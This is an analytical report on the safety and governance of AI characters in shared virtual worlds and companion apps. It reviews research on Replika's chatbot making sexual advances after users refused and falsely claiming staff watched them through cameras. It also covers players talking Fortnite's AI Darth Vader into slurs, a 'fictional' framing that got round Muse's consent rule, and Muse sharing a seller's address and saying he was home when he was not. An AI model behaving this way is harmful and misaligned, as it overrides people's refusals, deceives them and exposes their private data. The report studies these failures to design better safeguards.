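Even a good filter will let some abuse through when characters talk all day. If 100 characters each speak four lines a minute around the clock, they produce 576,000 lines a day. If one line in 1,000 is harassing and the filter catches 93% of those, as HarassGuard does with video, about 40 still reach people every day. The filter would also reject about 160,000 harmless lines a day. That is too many for a human team to review, so the program would have to replace rejected lines automatically.

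If a visitor has manoeuvred a character into producing abuse every time, each automatic replacement is another chance for abuse to get past the filter. If the filter misses 7% of abusive lines, the probability that one gets through is about 13% after two attempts and about 50% after ten. A platform should therefore allow only one retry, then make the character stay silent or say something fixed, such as that it would like to change the subject.

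A second filter could help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes. If two filters each miss 7% of abusive lines independently, about 0.5% will get past both. If both miss the same lines, the second adds nothing. The same applies to the character and its filter. If they use the same language model, the filter will probably treat a remark as friendly whenever the character does, and a trick that works on one may work on both. Operators often rely on instructions and filters of this sort, like the guardrails Epic Games put around its AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*.

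Even different models can fail together if they receive the same information. If the speech recogniser turns "stop it" into "stop in", both the character and the filter will treat it as an invitation. A text filter also can't detect that a character saying "come here" is standing between a woman and the door. A platform can reduce this risk by giving the checks different inputs. One could analyse the text, another the original audio, and ordinary code could measure distances. User complaints are the most independent check, because people notice things that none of the programs were designed to detect. A single button that stops the character and saves the last few minutes of its log would help both the target and the investigator.

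An AI guard should be subject to the same checks, since it is an AI character with the power to punish. Sabri and colleagues saw human moderators misuse their power four times, for instance by removing performers whose acts they disliked. Personal dislike would not drive an AI guard's decisions, but a group of users could send it false reports, and a large robot that follows a child around may frighten the child it is meant to protect. The platform's staff should be able to read the guard's log, and a person should be able to reverse its decisions quickly.

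If an operator doesn't declare an AI character, the platform can't see the character's drafts or demand a log. It can use only the tools it uses on people, including detectors that flag more than a quarter of harmless behaviour.

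## Replika: an AI that makes unwanted sexual advances

The best-documented case of an AI system harassing people comes from outside shared virtual worlds. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, is mainly a text companion. Each user designs and names a figure and chats with it privately, so the figure never meets other users. The case can't show what an AI-driven avatar would do in a crowded room, but it does show how a commercial AI character came to make sexual advances to people who had told it to stop, and why that didn't work.

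### Eight hundred complaints

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the American version of the Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They dropped 51,730 reviews that were very short or fairly long. The short ones lacked context, and the long ones would have cost more to process.
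2. A program that judges the tone of a text picked out the negative reviews, of which there were 35,105.
3. The language model GPT-3.5 labelled each of these according to whether it complained of sexual harassment by Replika, which the team defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. It flagged 1,040.
4. Human annotators read the 1,040 and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

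The team tested the third step on 500 reviews that two people had already labelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the two people scored 0.99 with each other. Adding GPT-3.5's labels gave 0.80 and adding GPT-4's gave 0.84, but GPT-4 would have cost much more.

The researchers then sorted the 800 complaints by what had happened:

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
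|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances tied to selling a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to tell | 317 | 39.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a review could belong in several rows. The shares in the other rows also look smaller because the total includes the reviews in the last row. If the researchers used that row only when nothing else fitted, 483 reviews contained usable detail, and 37% of those described advances that continued despite objections.

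Some reviewers said the chatbot continued its advances after they had typed "no" several times. Others had paid to make the companion a brother or a mentor, but it still flirted with them. It offered one reviewer blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. The chatbot told a few reviewers that Luka's staff were watching them through the camera, and they believed it. The researchers think it had probably made this up, but the reviewers were frightened, and one reported panic attacks and sleepless nights.

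We can't tell from these reviews how many users Replika harassed. The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of all the reviews, and never exceeded 2.97% in any month. These shares could overstate the rate among users, since people often write reviews because something went wrong. They could also understate it, because the team discarded long reviews and friendly ones, and no human read the reviews GPT-3.5 hadn't flagged, apart from the 500 test reviews. Most users never write a review, and the reviews don't record age or gender.

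The study is much better evidence of a pattern, because many people who had no obvious contact with one another described the same few failures. The timing of the complaints also suggests that Luka's decisions mattered. Complaints increased after the company moved to language models in 2020, and again around September 2022, when companions began sending "selfies". They peaked that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male figures, and fell sharply after it restricted sexual features in February 2023. Press coverage changed over the same months, so the timing isn't proof.

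### What users posted on Reddit

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 35,390 excerpts from screenshots of Replika conversations that 10,149 users posted to Reddit's main Replika forum between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest using their definitions.

The researchers found harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts and sorted it into six categories: harassment and violence (34.3%), breaches of what people expect in a relationship, such as callousness or manipulation (25.9%), false information (18.7%), verbal abuse and hate (9.4%), encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%), and privacy violations (4.1%). Sexual misconduct, part of the first category, made up 16.3% of the harmful cases and often arose in role-play.

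These figures don't measure prevalence either. Users post the conversations that amuse or upset them, and some had deliberately provoked the chatbot, for example by handing it virtual weapons. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm. Human coders found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, about 23%, compared with 29% for the whole collection.

The more useful part for governance is the way Zhang and colleagues describe the AI's part in each harm:

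| Role | Who starts it | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | The AI | Carries out the harmful act | Makes sexual advances to someone who has refused |
| Instigator | The AI | Draws the user towards the act | Brings drugs into a role-play |
| Facilitator | The user | Joins in or helps | Offers to help a user drink too much |
| Enabler | The user | Approves or fails to object | Agrees with praise for a Nazi leader |

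In a shared world, these roles would help a moderator distinguish a character that starts abusing people on its own from one that a visitor has talked into it. But they describe only the program and the user, so calling Replika the perpetrator leaves out the company that gave it erotic selfies and charged for them.

### The withdrawal of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka had until 23 February to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million. Around the same time, users noticed that their companions changed the subject whenever a conversation became sexual. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that Luka's chief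 executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied any connection between the new filter and the order, but the timing makes her denial hard to believe.

Many users were furious, and reasonably so, because Luka had advertised flirting and role-play and people had paid for it. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that the company gave no advance notice and that users grieved for companions they called "lobotomized". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man whose companion, Lily Rose, began to rebuff him in early February, after a three-year relationship that included a "marriage" in the app.

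In March Luka relented and let anyone who had opened an account before 1 February 2023 switch back to the earlier version, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Vice quotes Kuyda telling users that for some of them Replika had been "the most supportive relationship" they had ever experienced.

Replika users who complained of harassment and those who complained when Luka removed erotic content wanted compatible things. The first group wanted the advances to stop for them, and the second wanted to keep conversations they had chosen. Luka first gave every user erotic content, whether they wanted it or not, and then removed it for everyone. Letting people switch it back on was closer to the right answer, but Luka based eligibility on when they had opened their accounts, which has nothing to do with consent.

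The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 because, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for checking their age. When the Garante published its press release, *AI*, a court challenge to the decision was pending and a second inquiry, into how Luka had trained its model, had just begun. The fine may push companies to keep children out, but it gave nothing to the adults who kept receiving messages after saying no. Laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots came only later.

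### Muse and the people it imitates

The models behind the Replika complaints are now very old, and current ones handle a plain "stop" much better, though they can still fail when somebody rewords a request. Meta's personal AI agent Muse, whose September launch Axios covered in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), can chat sexually with adults. *Muse成人對話引爭議,Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman defended this to WIRED, saying adults may choose such conversations, and that Muse's terms require users to be at least 18 and forbid intimate images made without consent. Adult performers object that Meta repeatedly restricts their Instagram accounts, according to *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026).

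One of those performers, Vanniall, had heard from fans that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how Vanniall tested Muse by posing as such a fan. She asked it to play her at a convention and never say no in character, and Muse refused. She then suggested that it look up what she does professionally and let the character consent to that. Muse refused again, on the sensible ground that her work didn't amount to personal consent.

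But Muse did play a "fictional" Vanniall who was identical to the real one. This character agreed to every advance and escalated it, in a scene much like one in which a drunken fan had gripped the real Vanniall and pulled her towards the bathrooms until she threatened to call security. Cole repeated the experiment with herself as the subject and got the same result, as she wrote in *Way more terrifying than I expected* (2026). Two tests by people looking for a failure can't show how often it happens, but they do show that Muse's rule against inventing a real woman's consent could be bypassed by calling her fictional.

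Mr. Bungle's use of the voodoo doll was worse than Muse's role-play in one respect, because he used it on women's characters in front of a crowd, whereas the role-play was private and its user knew it was invented. But legba could read what was happening and protest, while Vanniall learned of her fans' conversations only because some of them told her. Bungle's sentences also showed that the women were unwilling, while Muse's character was enthusiastic. A fan who has rehearsed with a double that always agrees might expect the same of the woman he meets, though neither test provides evidence on this.

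The other half of the problem is real deception, as in a quarrel over a second-hand keyboard. The reviewer Matt Robb was selling the keyboard on Facebook and let Muse handle buyers. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, the program accepted a lower price, gave out his address and told a buyer who had arrived outside that he was there. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. The messages came from his account in the first person, so the buyer had no reason to suspect software. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that Meta was investigating and that Muse may have been acting on permission it already had.

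A shared world could combine the two cases if somebody gave an AI-driven avatar a real woman's name and face and brought it into a room where people took it for her. Whatever the avatar then agreed to would damage her reputation as well as her dignity. A platform that wants to prevent this should require the person's permission for any AI character that others would recognise as her, even if its creator claims the character is fictional.

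### Why a refusal didn't bind the model

Sales incentives probably explain the most troubling complaints. A language model might start flirting by accident, but somebody at Luka decided that a blurred photo should lead to a subscription offer. In the summer of 2024, well after the scandal, Replika's advertisements still promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Zhang and colleagues also found companions prompting users to buy virtual outfits or expressing jealousy of users' friends, which would tend to keep people spending and talking.

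Namvarpour and colleagues distinguish harassment by AI from harassment by people partly because the AI has no intent to harm. That is true of the program, but it excuses the company too easily. Luka may not have wanted to distress anyone, yet it chose to profit from sending people advances they hadn't asked for. Meta's internal rules suggest that companies' deliberate choices matter elsewhere too. According to The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI*, Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages that listed examples of romantic role-play with minors as acceptable. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about the document.

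Training is a second likely cause. By August 2021, Replika ran on a model that Luka had adjusted using feedback from its users. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that most of these users were young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If 70% of users approve of flirtatious replies and 30% reject them, a single model trained on all their votes learns to flirt with everybody. This might explain why the reviewer who kept downvoting advances still received them. Luka hasn't published enough about its training to confirm this.

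Weak memory made the problem worse, because a refusal can't affect a reply once it is no longer in the model's input. One reviewer told the chatbot that they had a boyfriend and only wanted friendship, but by the second day it was talking dirty to them. Better memory would help in cases like this, but many people received another advance immediately after saying no, when the refusal was surely still in the input.

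The settings looked like controls but evidently didn't constrain the model. Choosing "friend" or "brother" seems to have made romantic replies less likely at best, and nothing reliably blocked the ones that still came. But Luka's February 2023 filter stopped sexual role-play across the service within days. Even before that, according to Namvarpour and colleagues, the app used keywords to detect content reserved for paying customers, and one reviewer complained of being unable to mention a personal problem because it was slightly sexual. So the software could block sexual topics to protect sales, but it didn't block sexual advances when users refused them.

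The same weakness appears in the 2026 keyboard case. After Muse apologised, Robb explicitly told it not to share his address, but when he tested it with friends, it shared the address again. Muse has a separate component, Sentinel, which according to Axios decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. This is the right design because the model can't approve its own actions. But it helps only if the user's refusal reaches Sentinel, and Robb's apparently didn't.

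Namvarpour and colleagues recommend building AI companions around affirmative consent, which is voluntary, informed, specific, easy to give or refuse, and open to withdrawal at any time. They suggest a safeword, limits that users set at the start, and regular checks on whether the user is comfortable. The safeword is the best of these, as long as ordinary code recognises it and cuts off the topic before the model produces anything else. Repeated checks could themselves become pestering, especially if the person has already said no.

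### Adding a voice, a body and bystanders

Neither Replika study involved a character in a shared room, so how these causes would operate there is a matter of inference.

The sales incentive would almost certainly persist in a shared virtual world, and the advances could reach more people. Replika could make advances only to people who had installed it, and they could delete the app, whereas a character in a public room could approach everyone who came in. A platform could weaken the incentive by keeping sexual conversation off until a person turns it on, and by forbidding a character to offer anything for sale once a conversation has become sexual. It could check for such sales wherever payments go through its own system, although an operator might send customers to an outside website.

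Training on feedback could become even more lopsided. Visitors disturbed by the character will usually leave the room without rating anything, while those who enjoy it stay and keep talking. An operator who trains on conversation length would never see the objections.

The model would have more trouble remembering refusals in a shared room, because it would have to keep track of who had refused what. The platform could do this more easily by storing refusals alongside people's permissions to come close. Before the character speaks to someone, code could look up that person's refusals and tell the filter to reject any sexual line. Some sexual remarks would still get through, because they are harder to define than a distance of 1.2 metres.

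A voice would probably make the unwanted advances that did get through harder to bear, as some of Blackwell and colleagues' interviewees found when people harassed them. Software could also miss a quiet "no" over music and other voices. Companion-like agents are already moving towards voice. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta makes Muse agents speak* that Muse gained a voice, selected by the user, on 5 November.

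With a body, the character could act out what Replika only described. Users and companions wrote their role-play actions between asterisks, and a character built like ELLMA-T, which matches gestures to the words it generates, could turn such a line into a movement towards somebody's avatar. People would probably react physically, as the Würzburg participants did when they backed away from a scripted bot that came too close. The platform's check on movements could block such gestures. Some Replika reviewers already suspected that a real person was behind the advances, and a body might strengthen that suspicion in a world where people control most avatars.

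In a shared virtual world, bystanders could confirm what happened, vote the character out or report it, which is help that Replika users don't have. But they would also see the target's embarrassment, and some might find it funny. If a woman tells the character to stop and two onlookers urge it to continue, a model that tries to please everyone present may side with the onlookers. The platform should therefore make a refusal from the person the character is addressing override requests from anyone else, including the operator.

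## Fortnite's Darth Vader: an AI character provoked by players

Replika kept making advances to people who had told it to stop, but in Fortnite the players pressured the AI. On 16 May 2025, they spent a morning coaxing an AI Darth Vader into using language that its makers had forbidden.

Fortnite is an online game from the American company Epic Games, played on ordinary screens. In its best-known mode, players land on an island and fight until one person or squad is left. That Friday, Epic added Darth Vader, the villain of *Star Wars*, as an opponent whom a squad could defeat and then recruit. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), everyone in the squad could take turns talking to him by pressing a special button. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader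 in the films and died in 2024. His family had agreed to this.

### A morning of patches

The update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit got the character to swear, to the delight of her squad. The character was objecting to bad language, but it repeated the offending word. Forty minutes later, another user posted a clip containing a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced a hotfix, a small correction it can release without waiting for the next update, and said "this shouldn't happen again".

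GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that Epic later told a journalist it had made this fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. If that's right, the fix was probably in place before the clip of the slur appeared. Kotaku also reported that players kept finding ways to get the character to say slurs after Epic had dealt with the expletives. Epic then had to fix the slur separately, and explained that the character had been responding to how a player had worded a question.

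It is odd that these two lines got through, because a list of forbidden words, checked before the voice software spoke, should have stopped both. Such a list would not catch an insult made of ordinary words. One user claimed to have only asked the character whether it spoke Spanish and been told that Spanish was useful "for smugglers and spice-traders", according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. If the user's account is accurate, nobody had provoked that insult.

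### The safeguards around Vader

A spokesperson told Game File that Epic had prepared system instructions (the standing text that a model receives with each conversation) and filters to block replies that broke its rules or might harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative remarks about people's bodies and several other subjects. Players therefore got past both the instructions and the filters on the first day.

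Epic also turned the feature off by default for children. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, said that players under 13, or under the age of digital consent in their country, needed a parent's permission. According to Dark Horizons, a child without permission could neither talk to the character nor hear it. Blocking the character's voice matters because it protects a child whose older squadmates are goading the character, even when every filter fails. Epic Games' *Parental Controls* now has a general setting for AI features that covers Fortnite's talking characters. The setting does not help a 17-year-old or an adult who would rather not hear slurs.

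Players can also report what an AI character says. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* describes a separate category for these reports, Conversational AI, and says they will go to Epic's teams, but it doesn't mention a recording. Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite* explains how players can report each other's speech by submitting the last five minutes of audio from their devices. Disney said that nobody stored audio or transcripts of conversations with Vader. This is good for players' privacy, but it could leave a reviewer unable to check what the character said or who prompted it. A log of the character's own lines would show what it said, but not who prompted it.

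### Leaving the squad

If a player repeatedly tries to make the character break its rules, the spokesperson said, Vader "will eventually leave the squad", and that player can't recruit the character again during the same session. This is the most interesting safeguard because players who try to make a machine swear want a performance, and they can't get one after the character leaves.

Vader's desertion differs from a ban mainly in how little the player loses. Epic Games decides on sanctions against players case by case, according to severity, past offences and other factors, and players can appeal if they think a moderator made a mistake. That care is necessary because a ban separates people from their friends and from things they have paid for. A player whom Vader deserts loses one computer-controlled ally for one session. Software can make that decision on the spot, without a hearing,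 and can be wrong fairly often without giving anyone a serious grievance. The abuse also stops for everyone else who was listening.

The penalty falls on the whole squad, though. Three players who behaved well also lose their ally, and someone who wants to annoy them can drive the character away. Fortnite should be able to avoid this. Players press a button to speak, so the program can presumably identify the speaker, unlike Celeste AI's program in VRChat. The character could first stop answering the player who provoked it, and leave the squad only if another member also provokes it.

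The word "eventually" is a harder problem because Epic hasn't published how many attempts it allows. If the safeguards miss 7% of attempts and the character leaves after three, a player has about a 20% chance of success in one session. But the count restarts with each session, so the chance rises to about 66% over five sessions. Keeping the count for a week would keep the chance at about 20% for that week.

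Even a long record of players' attempts would not stop those who copy somebody else's trick. They may succeed on the first attempt, and if the filter misses the offensive reply, the program might not record an attempt at all. Having Vader leave works against people who keep failing. Epic needs quick fixes for a method that is already circulating on social media, and it needed more than one on 16 May.

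### Forty-two studies and two guardrails

Vader had more protection than most AI characters that researchers have built. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, mapped the academic work on NPCs that run on language models. They screened 377 papers and kept 42 that passed their checks for relevance and quality. In 37 of these, researchers relied on instructions that gave the character a role and limits, which are easy to write and easy for a determined player to defeat. Researchers built runtime guardrails, separate parts of the system that control the model's output during play, in only two papers, and used a moderation filter in a third paper.

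The figure of two in 42 slightly overstates the neglect. Twenty-two of the papers concern research agents and simulations, such as programs that play Minecraft by themselves, which often have no audience to offend. Only 20 concern characters that players meet, so the share among those could be as high as one in ten. The mapping also leaves out industry reports, so it can't show how well commercial games protect their characters. However, one of the two systems with guardrails is a game that teaches children about safety, and nobody had tested it against people trying to break it.

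Mian and colleagues describe a study of the mystery game *Vaudeville*, whose players got the characters to break their rules and then shared the methods that worked. Roughly the same thing happened with Vader, on a much larger scale. That scale helps explain why testing before release doesn't find everything. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters, which makes 50 million exchanges a day. If 100 testers each tried 200 exchanges a day for ten days, they would cover 200,000 exchanges, which the players would match in about six minutes.

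All the designs in the mapping assume one player talking to one character. Mian and colleagues warn that when several people share a character, a hostile player can alter its state for everyone who meets it later in the session, much as one visitor's provocation could affect Celeste AI's reply to the next. The remedy is to keep a separate history for each player, or to clear the history when a different person begins to talk. Either approach would make the character less fun for a squad of friends who want a joint conversation.

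The need for quick responses also works against safety. In the studies that measured it, large models running on remote servers took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, while players of fast games expect less than a second. Fourteen of the 42 papers used smaller or lighter models, partly for this reason. A squad in a gunfight would notice the delay from an extra check by another language model, though students in a language lesson hardly would. Fast checks, such as a list of forbidden words, are therefore especially useful in games.

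### Characters that anyone can build

Epic soon began to offer the same kind of technology to creators, the people who make games, called islands, inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025) introduced a tool called the Persona Device. According to TechSpot, the demonstration featured Mr. Buttons, a character whose only purpose was to talk the player into pressing a large red button.

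Epic renamed the tool "conversations" and opened it for testing on 16 April 2026 (Epic Games, *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations*, 2026). A newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, now generates the replies, and Epic adds its own safety layers. Creators could only experiment at first, but since 30 July 2026 they have been able to publish islands with these characters (Epic Games, *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*).

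A creator writes a personality and a set of facts for the character, then chooses a voice. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* suggests characters such as a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner. The creator can also have the model return a fixed value, which ordinary code uses to change the game. In one of Epic's examples, the city gates open if a player convinces a character that they are worthy.

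This makes provocation harder to recognise, because pressing a character until it gives way is now how the game is played. A program that ended the encounter whenever a player persisted would ruin the game with the gates. Fixed values at least limit what persuasion can achieve. If the code accepts only "open" or "closed", even the most persuasive player can only get an open gate. The character's speech has no such limit, so the character still needs filters and the right to leave.

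Creators must follow a set of rules that Epic added when it released the tool. Under rule 1.22 of Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), they may not:

- create a persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance
- create a persona that acts as a date, a romantic partner or another intimate companion
- try to get round Epic's safety systems, for instance by designing a persona to evade the content restrictions

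The penalties go up to an account ban. The general rules against harassment and hateful content apply as well.

The ban on romantic personas would have ruled out Replika's business. The rule is blunt, since adults may want such a character and can agree to it, but it suits a game with so many young players. Moderators can enforce much of it by reading creators' instructions. It is weaker against players who start the romance themselves. If someone flirts with the grumpy cat, its response depends only on the model and Epic's filters. The same is true when a player in distress asks a shopkeeper character for help, because its creator did not design it to give guidance.

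*Generative AI*, from the game platform Roblox, requires creators to declare extended interactions with AI, and players under 18 can't enter games with that label. An interaction counts as extended if, for example, the character remembers a player's earlier sessions. Fortnite's tool instead clears the character's memory after each round, for players of all ages. This limits how long one player's bad influence can last, but a player who asked the character to leave them alone would have to ask again in the next round.

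Epic's age-rating scheme fits poorly with how language models work. A persona must suit the age rating of its island, but the creator obtains that rating before the model generates the character's lines. Mian and colleagues argue that studios can't guarantee any rating for such characters. In practice, the creator relies on Epic's safety layers.

Epic's release notes also list two figures for creators: the share of players who talk to the characters, and how many times each of them does so. Players taking turns to make a character swear would raise both. Eligible creators can earn money through Epic's "engagement payouts", so they have a reason to leave such a character unchanged. If Epic showed them the number of reports and blocked replies next to those two figures, the problem would be harder to overlook.

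Epic protects some of its own characters more tightly. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced fixed voices and personalities for 36 of them, including 17 that creators can't edit. Locking those 17 prevents a creator from rewriting a familiar character as a bully, but it would not have prevented the events of 16 May, because the players who provoked Vader couldn't edit him either.

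### When someone else hears it

Suppose four people are playing on a creator's island. One goads an AI character into using a slur, and another, who belongs to the group the slur demeans, hears it. Apart from legal liability, the useful question for a platform is who should have to respond.

The player who goaded the character is usually the one to blame, just as Mr. Bungle's owner was to blame for what the voodoo doll wrote. But who hears the character matters as much as what the player intended. Loserfruit's squad was in on the joke, and a player who tests a character alone bothers nobody and may expose a fault that Epic needs to fix. The character could reasonably leave in all these cases, because leaving is a mild response. A suspension should require more, such as evidence that the player continued after someone present objected, or aimed the character at a particular person.

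Epic's rules place responsibility first on the creator: "your island is your responsibility". This is much less fair to someone whose friendly shopkeeper says something offensive than to someone who wrote a bully, because creators can't change the model or Epic's filters. They can rewrite or remove the character after a complaint, but Epic would first have to send them the offending line.

Epic should bear most of the responsibility for a harmful line that gets past the safety layers. It chose the model, runs those layers, receives the reports, and can correct every character at once. In the Vader incident, Epic had also created the character, so it could not blame another creator. Epic explained the slur by referring to the player's question. This was probably accurate, but it was a poor excuse, since anyone who releases a talking Darth Vader to an audience that includes teenagers should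 expect them to try to provoke him. To its credit, Epic also changed the character.

Google is less directly responsible for the incident than Epic. Customers can adjust the safety settings on Google's model, and Epic knows far better than Google who is playing and what they have agreed to hear. Google's responsibility grows if the same weakness appears in many companies' characters, because each company can patch its own product but only Google can repair the model.

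Actors and their families also have a stake in what an AI character says. Vader spoke the slur in the voice of James Earl Jones, whose family had consented to a character that would entertain fans of all ages. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA separately accused Llama Productions, the company that hires performers for Fortnite, of replacing their work with AI without bargaining, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). For its newer characters, Epic used independent actors who agreed to let it build voice models from their performances. This consent covers the use of a voice, but actors can't approve sentences that don't exist yet. It would be fair to give actors the right to withdraw their voices from a character that players repeatedly get to say offensive things.

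Reporting a slur won't stop the character from repeating it to bystanders. Epic could give every listener a button that immediately silences the character for that listener. If two people in the squad press it, the character could leave, even if the program has detected no provocation. That would catch cases the filters miss, including those where a player's trick worked the first time. Two squadmates could misuse the button to deprive the others of an ally, and in a competitive match they sometimes would. But the others could recruit the character again in the next match, and no player would have to be voted out.

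## Second Life, Horizon Worlds and VRChat: registering and labelling AI characters

Players knew that Fortnite's Darth Vader was a program, and Epic knew which of its characters ran on a language model. But when an AI signs in through an ordinary user account, other people may take it for a person, and the platform may not know to apply any special distance limits, filters or voting rules. Second Life has tried to solve this with registration. In Horizon Worlds, creators design AI characters with Meta's tools, and Meta runs the model behind them. VRChat has considered labels and rejected one kind.

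### Second Life's rules for bots

Linden Lab, the American company that runs Second Life, calls a program-controlled avatar a scripted agent. Its *Scripted Agent Policy* covers any script or program that automates access through the interfaces built for the Second Life viewer, the software people use to see the virtual world. The policy depends on how an avatar is operated, not what it can say, so it applies to language-model characters as well as simple greeters.

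In Second Life, the owner of an account that operates "primarily" as a scripted agent must declare this on a settings page. Linden Lab says it requires this because it wants accurate account statistics and search results. It doesn't promise that other users will see the declaration. Because of the word "primarily", someone who hands their avatar to an AI for an hour a day probably doesn't have to declare it.

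In Second Life, an operator's bots may send no more than 5,000 messages a day between them. A group notice counts once for every person who receives it, so a single notice to a group of 6,000 breaks the rule. Linden Lab set the limit to protect its servers, and it does little against harassment. A bot that insulted the same person every minute for three hours would use 180 messages, less than 4% of the allowance. The shared total is a good idea, though, because an operator gains nothing by adding more bots. A similar rule against harassment could limit how many messages all of an operator's bots together may send to somebody who hasn't replied.

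Operators also can't use bots to automatically buy cheap land from Linden Lab or to inflate a place's "traffic", the total minutes that visitors spent there the previous day. Linden Lab thus already forbids using bots to make a place look more popular than it is, and the same reasoning supports excluding AI accounts from votes.

The rule on privacy settings is the most useful one for someone trying to get away from an AI character. Residents can limit who contacts them, who sees whether they are online and who can find their location, and bots may not bypass those limits. An AI character therefore may not look up where someone went after they have shut it out, but it can still walk up to them if they meet in a public place.

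Residents report violations through the ordinary abuse form, under "Disturbing the Peace". Linden Lab's governance team investigates and can suspend or close the account, and the owner can appeal. The company may also ask an operator to explain what they do with personal data or to change how a bot works. LambdaMOO's arbitrators had no such power. For an AI character, changing its instructions may be more useful than banning it.

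The owner of a private region can also tick a box that keeps scripted agents out. Bellisseria, a residential area that Linden Lab runs, bans even properly marked bots. These barriers work only against bots whose operators have declared them, so honest operators lose access to places that dishonest ones can still enter.

### The AI Character Designer

In December 2024 Linden Lab released an early version of a tool for making language-model characters, built with the AI company Convai. Linden Lab's *Getting Started with the AI Character Designer* explains how it worked. Creators needed a paid membership on their main account and a second, free account for the character. They gave the character a name, a backstory and a way of speaking, set filters for sensitive subjects, and decided whether it could answer other people and whether it could start conversations. The character could follow someone,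 blow a kiss or throw a punch on request.

Turning the character on automatically marked its account as a scripted agent. This works better than a settings page for registering AI characters, because it doesn't depend on the operator remembering or being honest, and the company knows which paying member is behind the character.

Residents objected within days. SL Newser's *Linden Lab Announces Then Pauses AI Character Designer* (2025) reports that a forum thread had reached 17 pages when the company put the experiment on hold around the new year. Some people worried about the privacy of their chats. Others disliked the terms, which would make the creator responsible for everything the character said. One resident imagined a stranger coaxing a shop's bot into saying something vile and then reporting it for abuse.

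That objection is strong, because the stranger, the real culprit, would face no penalty. Linden Lab could also repair faults that no shopkeeper could, as Epic could for its creators in Fortnite. A Linden Lab employee answering the privacy complaints wrote that the company had "complete control over the pipeline", so it should have taken responsibility for those faults.

Linden Lab relaunched the tool for more users at the end of February 2025 and closed it on 1 September. modemworld.me's *LL announce a pause in the current SL AI character designer project* (2025) quotes the company as wanting time to evaluate what it had learned. That explanation doesn't show that abuse or disputes over responsibility ended the experiment. The closure demonstrated that a platform can remove an AI character completely if it hosts the character itself. The characters stopped working and Linden Lab kept none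 of their memories. Only the second accounts survived, as ordinary accounts their owners could log into.

### Bots with human names

One of the clearest complaints about unmarked bots concerned Linden Lab's own. In the *Scripted Agents* section of Second Life's feedback board, a resident describes visiting Castaway Cove, an island where visitors could talk to AI characters. Some were easy to spot, such as Greeter Bot, but others had names that any resident might use, like J1ve and xXFireEmberXx. The resident recognised these as bots only by noticing that their accounts were about as old as the other bots', and then asked one directly. It answered that it was speaking with someone else and would be happy to talk later.

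The same resident reported that Linden Lab hadn't marked the bots as scripted agents, and that another visitor had asked the resident, "Are you some kind of bot?" The episode shows that unmarked bots can also lead visitors to suspect real people of being bots, though one complaint can't show how many visitors were confused. The resident suggested a visible "[NPC]" tag above each bot's head. That would help newcomers more than a line in a profile, which they would have to open first.

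Someone who only hears an AI character could miss its label, so the character should also answer truthfully when people ask whether it is a person. Ordinary code could recognise the common forms of the question and give a fixed answer, whatever role the character is playing.

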